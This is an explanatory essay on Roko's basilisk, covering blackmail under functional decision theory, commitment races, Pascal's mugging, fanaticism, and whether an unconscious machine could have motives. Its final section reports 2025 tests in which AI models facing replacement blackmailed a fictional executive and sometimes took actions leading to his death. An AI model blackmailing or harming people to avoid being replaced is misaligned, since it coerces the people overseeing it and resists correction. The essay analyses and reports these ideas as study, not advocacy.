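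The order of events also differs. In the two blackmail cases, the blackmailer predicts what the target will do and then acts. In the basilisk, the person acts first, without receiving any letter, and has to predict the machine. The machine may not need to predict anyone, because it can find out what people did. If so, refusing cannot protect a person by changing the machine's forecast. It can only help by making punishment a bad policy in general, and one person's refusal has very little effect on whether the policy is worthwhile for the machine.

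A functional decision theorist treats the choice as one made for everyone who reasons about the problem in the same way, since they will all reach the same decision. If they all refuse, the machine gets no help from any of them. But people who reason differently may still give in, and if enough of them do, the policy of punishing those who refuse could benefit the machine.

Horosphere's post is partly for readers who worry that they learned about refusing too late for it to count. This worry makes sense in retro blackmail, where the researcher already has the code. It makes much less sense for the basilisk, because anything a person decides today comes before any decision by the machine.

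*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, which includes refusing blackmail. It argues that people can safely make this commitment now because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough to exploit them. That seems right, and a person can adopt the policy without accepting functional decision theory as an account of rational choice.

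### Objections to functional decision theory

Many academic philosophers think functional decision theory is wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his version of the blackmail case, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know nothing like this will ever happen to you again. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

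Schwarz also questions whether functional decision theory makes people better off. In a case he calls Procreation, you know that having children would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory, so if the theory recommended against having children, you might not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so the theory tells you to have them. People who follow causal decision theory don't have children and are happier.

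The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because someone who takes it will almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill argues that when you know what each option will bring, you should take the better one.

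A commenter under *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replies that critics judge functional decision theory by how it performs in situations that have practically no chance of happening. Averaged across everything that might happen, agents who refuse blackmail do better, provided the predictor is reliable enough. But Schwarz and MacAskill are asking what you should do once the unlikely situation has happened, and an average taken beforehand doesn't settle that.

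Functional decision theory is also hard to apply, because you have to imagine your decision procedure giving an output that it does not give, which is like imagining that 7 × 8 is 57. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and that nobody has a good account of how to reason from one. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same calculation. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. It is doing the same sums as ours if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different sums if it doesn't.

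Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. Their formula works only if it is given a map of which things depend on the decision procedure, and they say that working out how to draw this map is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Soares and Fallenstein also admit they have no fully satisfactory formal version of updateless decision theory.

These objections weaken the basilisk's reason to punish more than people's reason to refuse. If Schwarz is right, an agent should not accept a loss now because a prediction would otherwise have turned out differently, so the basilisk would be making a mistake whenever it punished someone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the machine could have a reason to punish, but people would also have a reason to refuse. The threat works best if the machine follows a logical decision theory and the people do not. This is possible, but those people would have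 to be confident that the machine will follow a theory they don't follow themselves.

### Who commits first

If both sides follow a logical decision theory, it is unclear which one would back down. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which agents accept acausal deals that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He acknowledged that nobody had proved this formally.

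It is difficult to prove that the threat would never be carried out, because both sides can try to make commitments. The target wants to be committed to refusing no matter what, so that threats are pointless, while the threatener wants to be committed to punishing no matter what, so that refusing is pointless. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. Each side therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done, which is known as a commitment race. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if developers let ordinary AI agents make binding commitments so that others can trust them, the same ability would make the agents' threats more credible.

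Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents can avoid the race by making unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and the first considers $5 each fair. If the second demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, the first agrees slightly less than five times in six. The second then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for a fair share would have been better. If a blackmailer is entitled to nothing, the same reasoning suggests never giving in.

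*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post, recommends refusing a threat if you know nothing about what the threatener stands to gain or lose. That describes our knowledge of a future superintelligence fairly well. A commenter objects that you would still get out of the way of a rolling boulder, since refusing to move won't stop it. Threateners therefore have an incentive to seem equally unaffected by refusal.

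*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that superintelligences could avoid disaster by choosing reasonable commitments before they examine each other. In its example, two of them divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51% and to punishing the other for taking too much. Each ends up with 47%, which is wasteful but not disastrous. In April 2025 the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, then reported a possibly fatal flaw three days later. An agent might do well to yield to an opponent that made itself as unyielding as a boulder without foreseeing that the agent would yield. But if agents do that, making oneself unyielding can be advantageous after all.

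A participant in the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* also disputes Yudkowsky's confidence that superintelligences will avoid these races. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it started with, so if those beliefs are wrong, it may bind itself to a bad policy.

Nobody has shown that a logical decision theory makes an agent immune to blackmail. This matters a good deal for superintelligences that can read each other's code, but less for the basilisk, because a commitment to punish influences only people who can tell that the machine has made it.

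One idea for limiting the harm from threats is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, something it is made to care about so that blackmailers will threaten that instead of what really matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests this on language models. One of the prompts in its experiments is an instruction always to give in to highly effective threats and never to give in to empty ones, such as a threat to kill someone who is immortal. By that standard, a person would have to establish that the basilisk's threat is not empty before giving in to it.

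### Being feared without punishing anyone

Yudkowsky's main objection in 2014 was that people cannot establish that the machine would carry out its threat. A machine that wanted to blackmail us would prefer to have us believe in the punishment and never inflict it. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting while the other cooperates. To rule out defection, the other player needs very detailed knowledge of how the first one thinks. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it, even if they were trying to be.

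In the previous section's invented example, fear of punishment brought the machine 50 units of help, and punishing everyone who refused reduced that gain by about 20. The machine gets the 50 units because people expect punishment, whether or not it later punishes anyone. Punishing people is therefore worthwhile only if it makes them more likely to have expected it. With these numbers, people would have to know enough about the machine to be about 40 percentage points more likely to expect punishment from one that will punish than from one that won't.

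If the machine lost a hundredth as much by punishing people, a difference of 0.4 points would be enough. But there would still have to be some difference, and it is hard to see where it would come from. Someone who reads about the basilisk today will be equally frightened whichever machine people eventually build, because their fear depends on a blog post and their own temperament, and neither is connected to the machine's code.

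Horosphere replied that people only need to understand the short argument for punishing. But there is an equally short argument for bluffing. People can't check whether the machine will carry out its threat, so it should save its resources. Horosphere could answer that people who understand this argument will expect a bluff and won't help, so the machine has to punish after all. But this works only if people's conclusions follow the machine's. If they don't, the machine can bluff. The reply therefore assumes the connection it was supposed to establish.

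The connection would exist if every possible superintelligence were certain to be convinced by the argument for punishment. That is very doubtful because, as described above, people who have studied these problems for years disagree about what a rational agent would do.

People often predict what someone will do from how similar people have behaved, without modelling how that person thinks. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor works this way, using records of earlier players. Its author finds it unclear whether functional decision theory would still recommend taking one box, and thinks the theory applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. Humans cannot simulate a superintelligence, and they have no records of earlier ones. They can only guess what such a machine would do, which gives it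 little reason to carry out the threat.

Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around the ones he had published. Nobody else can assess arguments he has kept to himself, so they should not count for much, but the published objection is strong enough without them.

### A machine that wants to punish

All of these objections assume that punishing people is an instrumental goal, pursued only as a means to being built. They do not apply to a machine for which punishment is a final goal, pursued for its own sake. Such a machine would not regard the punishment as a waste, so it could follow causal decision theory and still carry out the threat, whether or not anyone had predicted its behaviour or the threat had ever worked. A commenter under *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* similarly argues, more generally, that a powerful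 AI with hostile values could cause extreme suffering without any acausal reasoning.

People show something like this when they take revenge despite great harm to themselves. Schwarz thinks this helps to explain how people can resist blackmail without functional decision theory. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave them alone. He suggests that evolution may have favoured such feelings because similar situations were common among our ancestors. If an AI became vengeful in the same way, through repeated dealings with others, it would presumably take revenge on those who had cheated or attacked it, rather than on people who had merely failed to help build it.

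Designers are more likely to give a machine this goal deliberately than by accident. As the previous section explained, fear of the basilisk alone would give most engineers little reason to do that. Designers could also produce a hostile machine by accident, but few of the many goals it might end up with would single out people who had heard of it and declined to help. Giving in to the threat would not be a reliable defence either, since a machine that punishes for its own sake might not spare those who helped.

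## The case for ignoring very unlikely punishers

The objections in the previous section leave open the possibility that a machine will someday punish someone. A nervous reader could accept all of them, put the chance of punishment at one in a billion, and still decide to help, because torture would be so much worse than giving some money away. Pascal's wager has the same form. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* discusses the religious side of this similarity, but most of the dispute is about how to weigh small probabilities against large stakes.

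### The wager

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to live as a Christian even if you doubt that God exists. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the possible results. If God exists, believers get eternal bliss and unbelievers get eternal punishment. If God doesn't exist, believers waste some hours in church and unbelievers save that time. Since the stakes are infinite if God exists and small if he doesn't, any chance that he exists seems to be enough reason to live as a Christian.

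For the basilisk, the table looks like this, where c is the cost of helping and D is how bad the punishment would be:

| | A machine punishes people who didn't help | No machine punishes anyone |
|---|---|---|
| You help | You lose c | You lose c |
| You don't help | You lose D | You lose nothing |

If the punishing machine has probability p, its punishment would do harm D, and helping it requires a sacrifice c, then helping is the better bet when p × D > c. If the punishment is a billion times as bad as the sacrifice, this holds whenever p is more than one in a billion.

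RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* notes some differences between the basilisk and Pascal's wager. The basilisk's punishment seems to be finite, though very large, so it matters how small the probability is. People who help are spared punishment but get no heaven. They also have to give up all the money they can spare, which is a much larger sacrifice than going to church.

### Rival punishers

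The usual objection to Pascal is that he considered only one god. There might be a god who favours a different religion, or one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, for every machine that punishes people who did not help, we can imagine another that punishes people who did. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an opposing AI was just as reasonable a guess as Roko's.

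Some of these rivals are far-fetched. RationalWiki's example is the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its tortured existence and torments the last five people alive. If people expected such a machine, their best course would be to obstruct AI research.

Other rivals are easier to imagine. For example, two groups might be building superintelligences with different goals. Anyone who helps one group makes the other group's machine less likely to take control, so that machine would have the same reason to punish them as Roko's machine has to punish people who do nothing. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* credits a version of this argument to a LessWrong user called Interstice, who thought so many possible machines would compete for our help that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any of them.

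A well-meaning machine might also act against people who give in to blackmail, to discourage blackmailers. A milder option, which Yudkowsky suggested in his 2010 reply (reproduced on LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk*), is for a friendly AI to cancel out whatever people did because of blackmail, so that no blackmailer gains by it.

To see what rivals do to the wager, suppose that machine A would punish everyone who did not help it, and machine B would punish everyone who did help A. Helping A costs 1 unit, and either punishment costs a billion units. The table shows the average loss for three invented pairs of guesses, each in chances per 100 million:

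| Chance of A | Chance of B | Loss if you help A | Loss if you don't | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 21 | 30 | Help |
| 2 | 3 | 31 | 20 | Don't help |
| 3 | 3 | 31 | 30 | Don't help |

Changing each guess by one in 100 million reverses the advice. If q is the probability of B, helping is better only when (p − q) × D > c, which here means that A must be more likely than B by more than one in a billion. Nobody can estimate the chances of two imaginary machines that precisely. A worse punishment makes the advice depend on an even smaller difference. If each punishment did a trillion units of harm, a difference of just over one in a trillion would make helping the better choice.

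The objection requires only that we have no idea whether A or B is more likely, not that they are exactly equally likely, which would be a strange coincidence. Our best guess at the difference in likelihood is then zero, and helping still requires a definite sacrifice.

RationalWiki adds that the basilisk would have the same problem, because it could not prove that it was not in a simulation run by a more powerful AI to see whether it would torture people. If it took unlikely punishers seriously, it might have to worry about that AI.

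*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020) argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one when they consider Pascal's wager. Perhaps someone who has only ever heard of Roko's machine is equally blameless for ignoring its rivals. But this would excuse the person's reasoning without making Roko's machine any likelier than the others. The same defence also allows a Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim Pascal to reach three different conclusions.

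### Pascal's mugging

Some critics attribute the problem with Pascal's wager to its infinite stakes, since infinite quantities cause trouble in many calculations. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a similar problem with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if refused, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

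In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3^^^^3 is far larger again, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. Under a common rule for assigning probabilities, a hypothesis becomes less likely as its shortest description gets longer. The stranger can make the number of victims vastly larger while barely lengthening the story, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky expected people to laugh the threat off, but he worried that an AI designed to maximise expected value would pay.

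In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story with a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to use magic to give him extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he would break even at 10 quadrillion days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days on average. That is a net gain of 99 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

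The basilisk's threat can grow in the same way, from a year of torture to a million years, or from one copy to a billion. Roko used this kind of reasoning himself. According to RationalWiki, a commenter in 2010 thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's machine. Roko replied that the stakes could outweigh such a small probability, because 10^50 lives depended on reducing existential risk. A commenter under *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* took Horosphere to be arguing that some torture would be painful enough to matter more than anything else, and answered that it would also have to be likely enough.

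In one respect, the basilisk gives us less reason to comply than the mugger does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another replied that the mugger said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The mugger's statement is therefore some evidence, however slight, about which choice is dangerous. We have no such statement from a future machine, only Roko's guess about what one might do, and other people can guess the opposite.

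### Limiting the stakes or ignoring small chances

One way to resist the mugger is to limit how much any outcome can count, which economists call having a bounded utility function. If nothing can be more than a million times as bad as what you give up by helping, you can ignore any punisher with a probability below one in a million. But all outcomes near the limit then become almost equally bad. If a thousand years of torture is already close to the limit, a million years is barely worse, and shortening the million years to a thousand would hardly be worth sacrificing anything. That seems wrong, especially if the person suffering is someone else.

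Another way is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, suggests there may be a principled reason for this, because very small probabilities may break an assumption behind expected utility theory. According to the post, the exact cut-off would still be somewhat arbitrary.

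A cut-off also works badly for risks that add up, because someone who ignores each small risk separately will miss the total. A one-in-a-million chance of death is well below Buffon's limit, but someone who takes that chance a million times has about a 63% chance of dying.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than the certainty of something modest if the prize is large enough. Most people don't want to be fanatics in this sense, but fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The person may swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap makes the prize ten times as long and multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.999.

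Each swap looks sensible by itself, but after 50,000 of them the person has about a two in 10^22 chance of getting anything and will almost certainly die that day. A person can avoid both this outcome and fanaticism only by refusing some swap that offers ten times as much for a barely smaller chance, or by denying that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement.

Hayden Wilkinson goes further and defends fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that people who reject it may have to turn down a gamble that they know they would accept after learning more about ancient history, whatever they learned. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. So there is no agreed answer to the mugger, and every proposal has a conclusion its supporters would rather not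 accept.

Fanaticism might lead a person to do something very strange, but there is no particular reason to think that would be helping the basilisk. A consistent fanatic has to consider every small chance of an enormous outcome, including all the rival punishers and any machine that might give vast numbers of people good lives. If someone makes Roko's machine more important by imagining a longer punishment, someone else can do the same for its rivals.

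### Are the possibilities really symmetrical?

Horosphere answers that the basilisk differs from Pascal's mugger because it could arise on our planet within a few decades and would have ordinary causal links to the people it threatened. Engineers are trying to build very capable machines, whereas nobody has a plan for producing magic powers from outside the universe. A defender could add that existing helps with almost any goal, so a machine seems more likely to be glad that people built it than to resent them for it.

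These are good reasons to take superintelligence seriously, and they make Ellison's supercomputer seem like a weak rival. But they don't address rivals that would come from the same AI research. If many people are working on AI, machines A and B both become more likely. The advice depends on the difference between their probabilities, and raising both doesn't tell us which is larger.

The two main versions of the basilisk are almost rivals. Roko's machine shares humanity's goals and wants people to give more money to reducing existential risk. Horosphere's machine mainly wants to exist, and it will exist only if people fail to give AI good goals. A researcher who works slowly and carefully to make AI safe is helping Roko's machine and obstructing Horosphere's, so someone who fears both has no obvious way to satisfy both.

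Horosphere doubts that competition would protect us, because superintelligences able to influence people acausally should also be able to cooperate with each other. They might agree to punish anyone who had helped none of them. But they could just as well agree to leave people alone, which would use fewer resources, and some of them might care about human welfare. We would need to know far more about their goals to be confident that they would choose punishment.

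An argument built on realistic facts can also be a mugging. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger claims no magic powers and asks only for a pint of beer. The mugger's argument combines plausible facts about humanity's long-term future with the minute chance that an everyday action could change it. Similarly, a superintelligence might be very likely to exist, but your help might barely reduce your chance of being punished, or might even increase it.

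### One in 500

Roko thought the risk was small but not minute. A few months after his post, he wrote that he wished he had never come across ideas with so much potential for self-harm, even allowing for the small probability. According to IFLScience's article *Roko's basilisk*, he described that probability as "not a very small one, mind you. More like 1/500 type numbers here". He did not say exactly what the figure covered, which might have been the chance that he would be punished or something broader.

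One in 500 is 20 times Buffon's limit, too high to count as a Pascalian probability, and people routinely insure against less likely events. Someone who accepts this figure for their own chance of punishment cannot dismiss the basilisk as too improbable. Capping how much an outcome can matter wouldn't do much to justify ignoring it either, unless the cap was so low that torture counted as less than 500 times as bad as the burden of helping.

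But the figure is hard to justify. The version with copies of the dead requires all seven premises from the first section to be true. If they were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 41%, given the ones before it, for the combined probability to reach one in 500. The version with living victims has five premises, so each would need about 29%. In the seven-premise version, someone who gave only a 1% chance to the machine carrying out its threat would need about 76% for each of the other six premises. Given the objections in the previous section, even 1% seems generous.

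A one-in-500 chance of being punished for refusing to help would not be a sufficient reason to help, either. A person would still need to know the chance of being punished for helping, and whether refusing blackmail on principle would make them safer. If there really were a one-in-500 chance that somebody would build a machine that tortured people, the sensible response would be to try to prevent it, as with any other dangerous technology. Roko reached roughly that conclusion in 2010, when he wanted designers to choose a different goal. By 2020, according to RationalWiki, he was comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager and arguing that the many-gods objection defeats both.

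## The objection that a machine without consciousness has no motive

Most of the arguments so far assume that a superintelligence could want something, if only to have existed sooner. The philosopher John Searle denied that a computer could want anything, because he thought that real motives require consciousness and that running a program does not make a machine conscious. On his view, a computer could never set out on its own to punish people. Searle argued this in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and was not discussing Roko's Basilisk. But if he was right, the threat fails at its seventh premise, that the machine has the required motives.

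### Searle's argument

Searle's best-known thought experiment is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to write replies that convince them he speaks Chinese. He doesn't understand a word of it. Searle concluded that computers don't understand anything either, because they too only manipulate symbols according to rules. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), published after Searle's death that September, still uses the Chinese room to distinguish what AI does from human thought.

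In the 2014 review, Searle went further and claimed that machines don't compute unless someone interprets them. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a sceptical blog post, quotes the passage. The word "computer" originally referred to people who did calculations. A person who adds 2 and 2 really is adding, whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes that people have arranged to read as a sum. Searle called the electrical changes observer-independent and the computation observer-relative. Money is also observer-relative, since a banknote is only paper unless people treat it as money.

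Searle accepted that for many purposes only behaviour matters. If a computer can fly a plane, it makes no difference whether it has experiences. But he argued that if we fear a malicious superintelligence, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and that without consciousness it cannot be. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) quotes and disputes this argument in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*.

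Searle accepted that a machine might be conscious. In an earlier exchange in The New York Review of Books, he explained that running a program is not enough, and that a conscious artefact would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's. In his review, he compares this to the way an artificial heart has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart does not do. An artificial heart needs no muscle tissue, and perhaps an artificial brain would need no neurons. Searle's position is a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains or bodies, which a simulation does not reproduce. His version left open whether other materials could do the same job, so his objection applies to superintelligences that are programs running on computers, but not to every possible machine.

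Searle still thought computers could be dangerous. He found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human in sight. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers, like any other tool, are dangerous only when people misuse them. One version of the basilisk therefore remains possible even if Searle was right. If frightened engineers programmed a machine to punish people who did not help, the machine would not need a motive of its own because it would be carrying out theirs.

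### Schneider's argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider also considers machines with no inner life, but she finds them more worrying. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien*, a 2016 article for the magazine *Nautilus*, she points out that people value other creatures partly because they recognise that they are conscious too. Most of us would recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple. A conscious AI could recognise from its own experience that we have experiences too. An AI that felt nothing would have no experience to draw on, and Schneider asks why it would value conscious life as we do.

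Schneider thinks a superintelligence might well lack consciousness. Companies have reason to avoid building conscious machines, because putting them to work could lead to accusations of slavery. A superintelligence that redesigned itself might also remove consciousness to save effort. In humans, consciousness accompanies new tasks that need attention, whereas an experienced driver on a familiar road does much of the driving without it. Schneider suggests that almost nothing would be new to a machine with expert knowledge of everything. This is speculative, since a superintelligence would presumably take on harder problems as it solved the easier ones, and it might have to deal with other superintelligences.

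Searle's unconscious machine is no threat because it wants nothing, while Schneider's is a threat because it may pursue its goals without caring what happens to us. People who say that an unconscious machine would have no motive often run together three claims:

- It would have no goals at all.
- It would have no hatred, vengefulness or compassion.
- It would have no reason to care about what humans experience.

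Only the claim about goals would rule out punishment. A machine could have no emotions and care nothing for human experience, and still hurt people to achieve some other goal.

### Whether it would have goals

Searle had written that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger lies in the behaviour, whatever the inner processes are like. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious.

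*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops the point with one of Searle's own examples. Searle had denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. In MIRI's scenario, you are trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue could crush you. You would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it counts as a chess player. In this sense, a machine's goals are the outcomes it steers towards.

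MIRI also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of defective code. The case is good evidence that software can do great damage without malice. It is weaker evidence that software can pursue goals without consciousness, because the loss wasn't the program's goal.

Bostrom had allowed for Searle's objection in the book Searle was reviewing. As MIRI points out, Bostrom called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he said he thought a machine could have genuine thoughts about the world, contrary to Searle, but that his argument did not depend on this.

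Nick Bostrom's argument rests on the orthogonality thesis, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He allows that a very intelligent machine might contain nothing resembling human beliefs and desires. Some critics find this incoherent because they can't see how anything could reason about means without desiring an end. But if a machine can plan, either it has desires or planning doesn't require them. To maintain his objection, Searle would have to say that the machine only appears to plan.

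The thesis is about which goals are possible. It removes an argument against the basilisk, but it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely, or give any reason to expect a machine that cares about being built sooner.

Philosophers have also described desire in ways that leave out feeling. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1984 that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. This fits many ordinary desires. You can spend 30 years wanting your savings to last through retirement and feel nothing about it for most of that time, including when you are asleep. A machine could have desires of this kind.

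In 1994, Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, conscious beings who are rooted to the ground and cannot act, but who hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains. If they really have desires, that is a serious problem for Stalnaker's definition, because desire can't just be a disposition to act, and perhaps feeling is the essential part of it. But the Weather Watchers never act, and people fear the basilisk because of what it might do. If we decide that only beings with feelings have desires, we will need another word for whatever directs the machine's behaviour, but the machine will be just as dangerous.

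Searle's answer, given elsewhere, was that a sleeping person's desire counts as mental because it could become conscious, while nothing in a computer ever could. He also distinguished real desires from "as if" desires, as when people say that water wants to run downhill. On his view, Deep Blue's desire to win is only of the "as if" kind.

Searle's argument leaves out a system's ability to get round obstacles to the same outcome, which does not depend on how anyone interprets the system. The psychologist William James illustrated this ability in 1890. If you put a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings press against the card and stay there, but if you build a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo looks for a way round. Deep Blue is much more like Romeo in this respect, because when an opponent blocks one plan it finds another. Deep Blue is a convenient example for Searle because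 winning at chess depends on human conventions, whereas a robot could crush someone without any such convention.

Formal models of planning also suggest that planning doesn't in itself require consciousness. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in a single equation. AIXI considers an enormous range of hypotheses about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No step in the equation involves feeling anything. However, AIXI would need infinite computing power, so it doesn't prove that a practical machine could plan without consciousness.

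One can agree with Searle about machine minds and still think his conclusion misses the danger. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed along with Bostrom's, replied in The New York Review of Books. He agreed that digital systems cannot think or know anything and are "no cleverer than a toaster", but wrote that what mattered was how much our surroundings increasingly allow them to achieve. Searle responded that all information depends on conscious minds, which does not address Floridi's point. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Searle's arguments undermined their work on AI. The discussion quotes the philosopher David Chalmers making a point similar to Floridi's, that systems that produce intelligent-seeming behaviour will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

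Searle's claim about computation is a stronger objection to another part of the case for the basilisk, its reliance on functional decision theory. A commenter under *On the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings (Part 1)* makes a similar claim more bluntly, that "algorithms are not real". Functional decision theory requires a fact about whether a person's prediction and a machine's decision come from the same calculation. If the calculation a system performs depends on how someone interprets it, there may be no such fact, as MacAskill also meant to suggest with the foreign calculator. Acausal blackmail would then have no basis, though a machine could still threaten people in the ordinary way.

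### Whether it could hate or pity anyone

Searle's argument is stronger when applied to emotions. In everyday speech, hatred and compassion are feelings, so a machine that feels nothing has neither. It might still have internal states that affect its behaviour in some of the same ways, such as a state, triggered by obstruction, that makes it more likely to retaliate. Its behaviour would then look vengeful, and its lack of feeling would matter little to anyone it attacked.

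The online material for If Anyone Builds It argues that doing something and feeling it depend on different machinery. If you sent the right nerve signals to a body with no brain, it would go through the motions of a sneeze without the sensation. Curiosity may be similar. Curious people investigate surprising things and feel a certain way as they do, but a machine could investigate without the feeling. A sneeze is only a reflex, so it proves little about complicated thought. The online material accepts that feelings may help humans reflect on their own thinking, but replies that other designs could do that job differently, just as robot arms work without blood.

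Punishment can be separated from anger in the same way. Suppose a library's software sets its own fines for late books and adjusts them to get as many back on time as possible. If heavy fines work best, it might start imposing fines that no librarian chose. The software needs a target outcome, a way to predict how fines affect that outcome, and the power to impose them. Anger at late readers or pleasure in collecting the money would add nothing. Searle could fairly say that the aim of getting the books back belongs to the library rather than the software, but readers would still have to pay the fines.

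The cognitive scientist Jim Davies (2016), in *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, mentions viruses as an example of something dangerous that has no consciousness, and MIRI mentions invasive species, which drive out competitors without hating them. These are good examples of harm without malice, but not of punishment, because viruses and invasive species don't choose their victims based on what the victims did.

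Angry people sometimes retaliate even when it can no longer do them any good. A machine without anger would need some other reason to punish people after the fact, such as a logical decision theory or an explicit rule from its builders. The objection therefore has some force against a machine that reasons causally and simply wants to have existed sooner. A machine without feelings would also have no taste for cruelty, and so no reason to hurt people more than its goals required. But pity would not make it stop early, and its resolve would not fade with time as human anger usually does.

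### Models that blackmailed a fictional executive

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests that bear on whether blackmail requires human-like feelings. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company tested 16 models from several developers in made-up situations. In the best-known one, a model worked for a fictional company and could read its email. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. The researchers had left it little choice except to accept its replacement or blackmail that person over the affair.

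Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a still more artificial scenario, most of the models took an action that led to the fictional executive's death. Anthropic said it had deliberately forced a choice between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer better options. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

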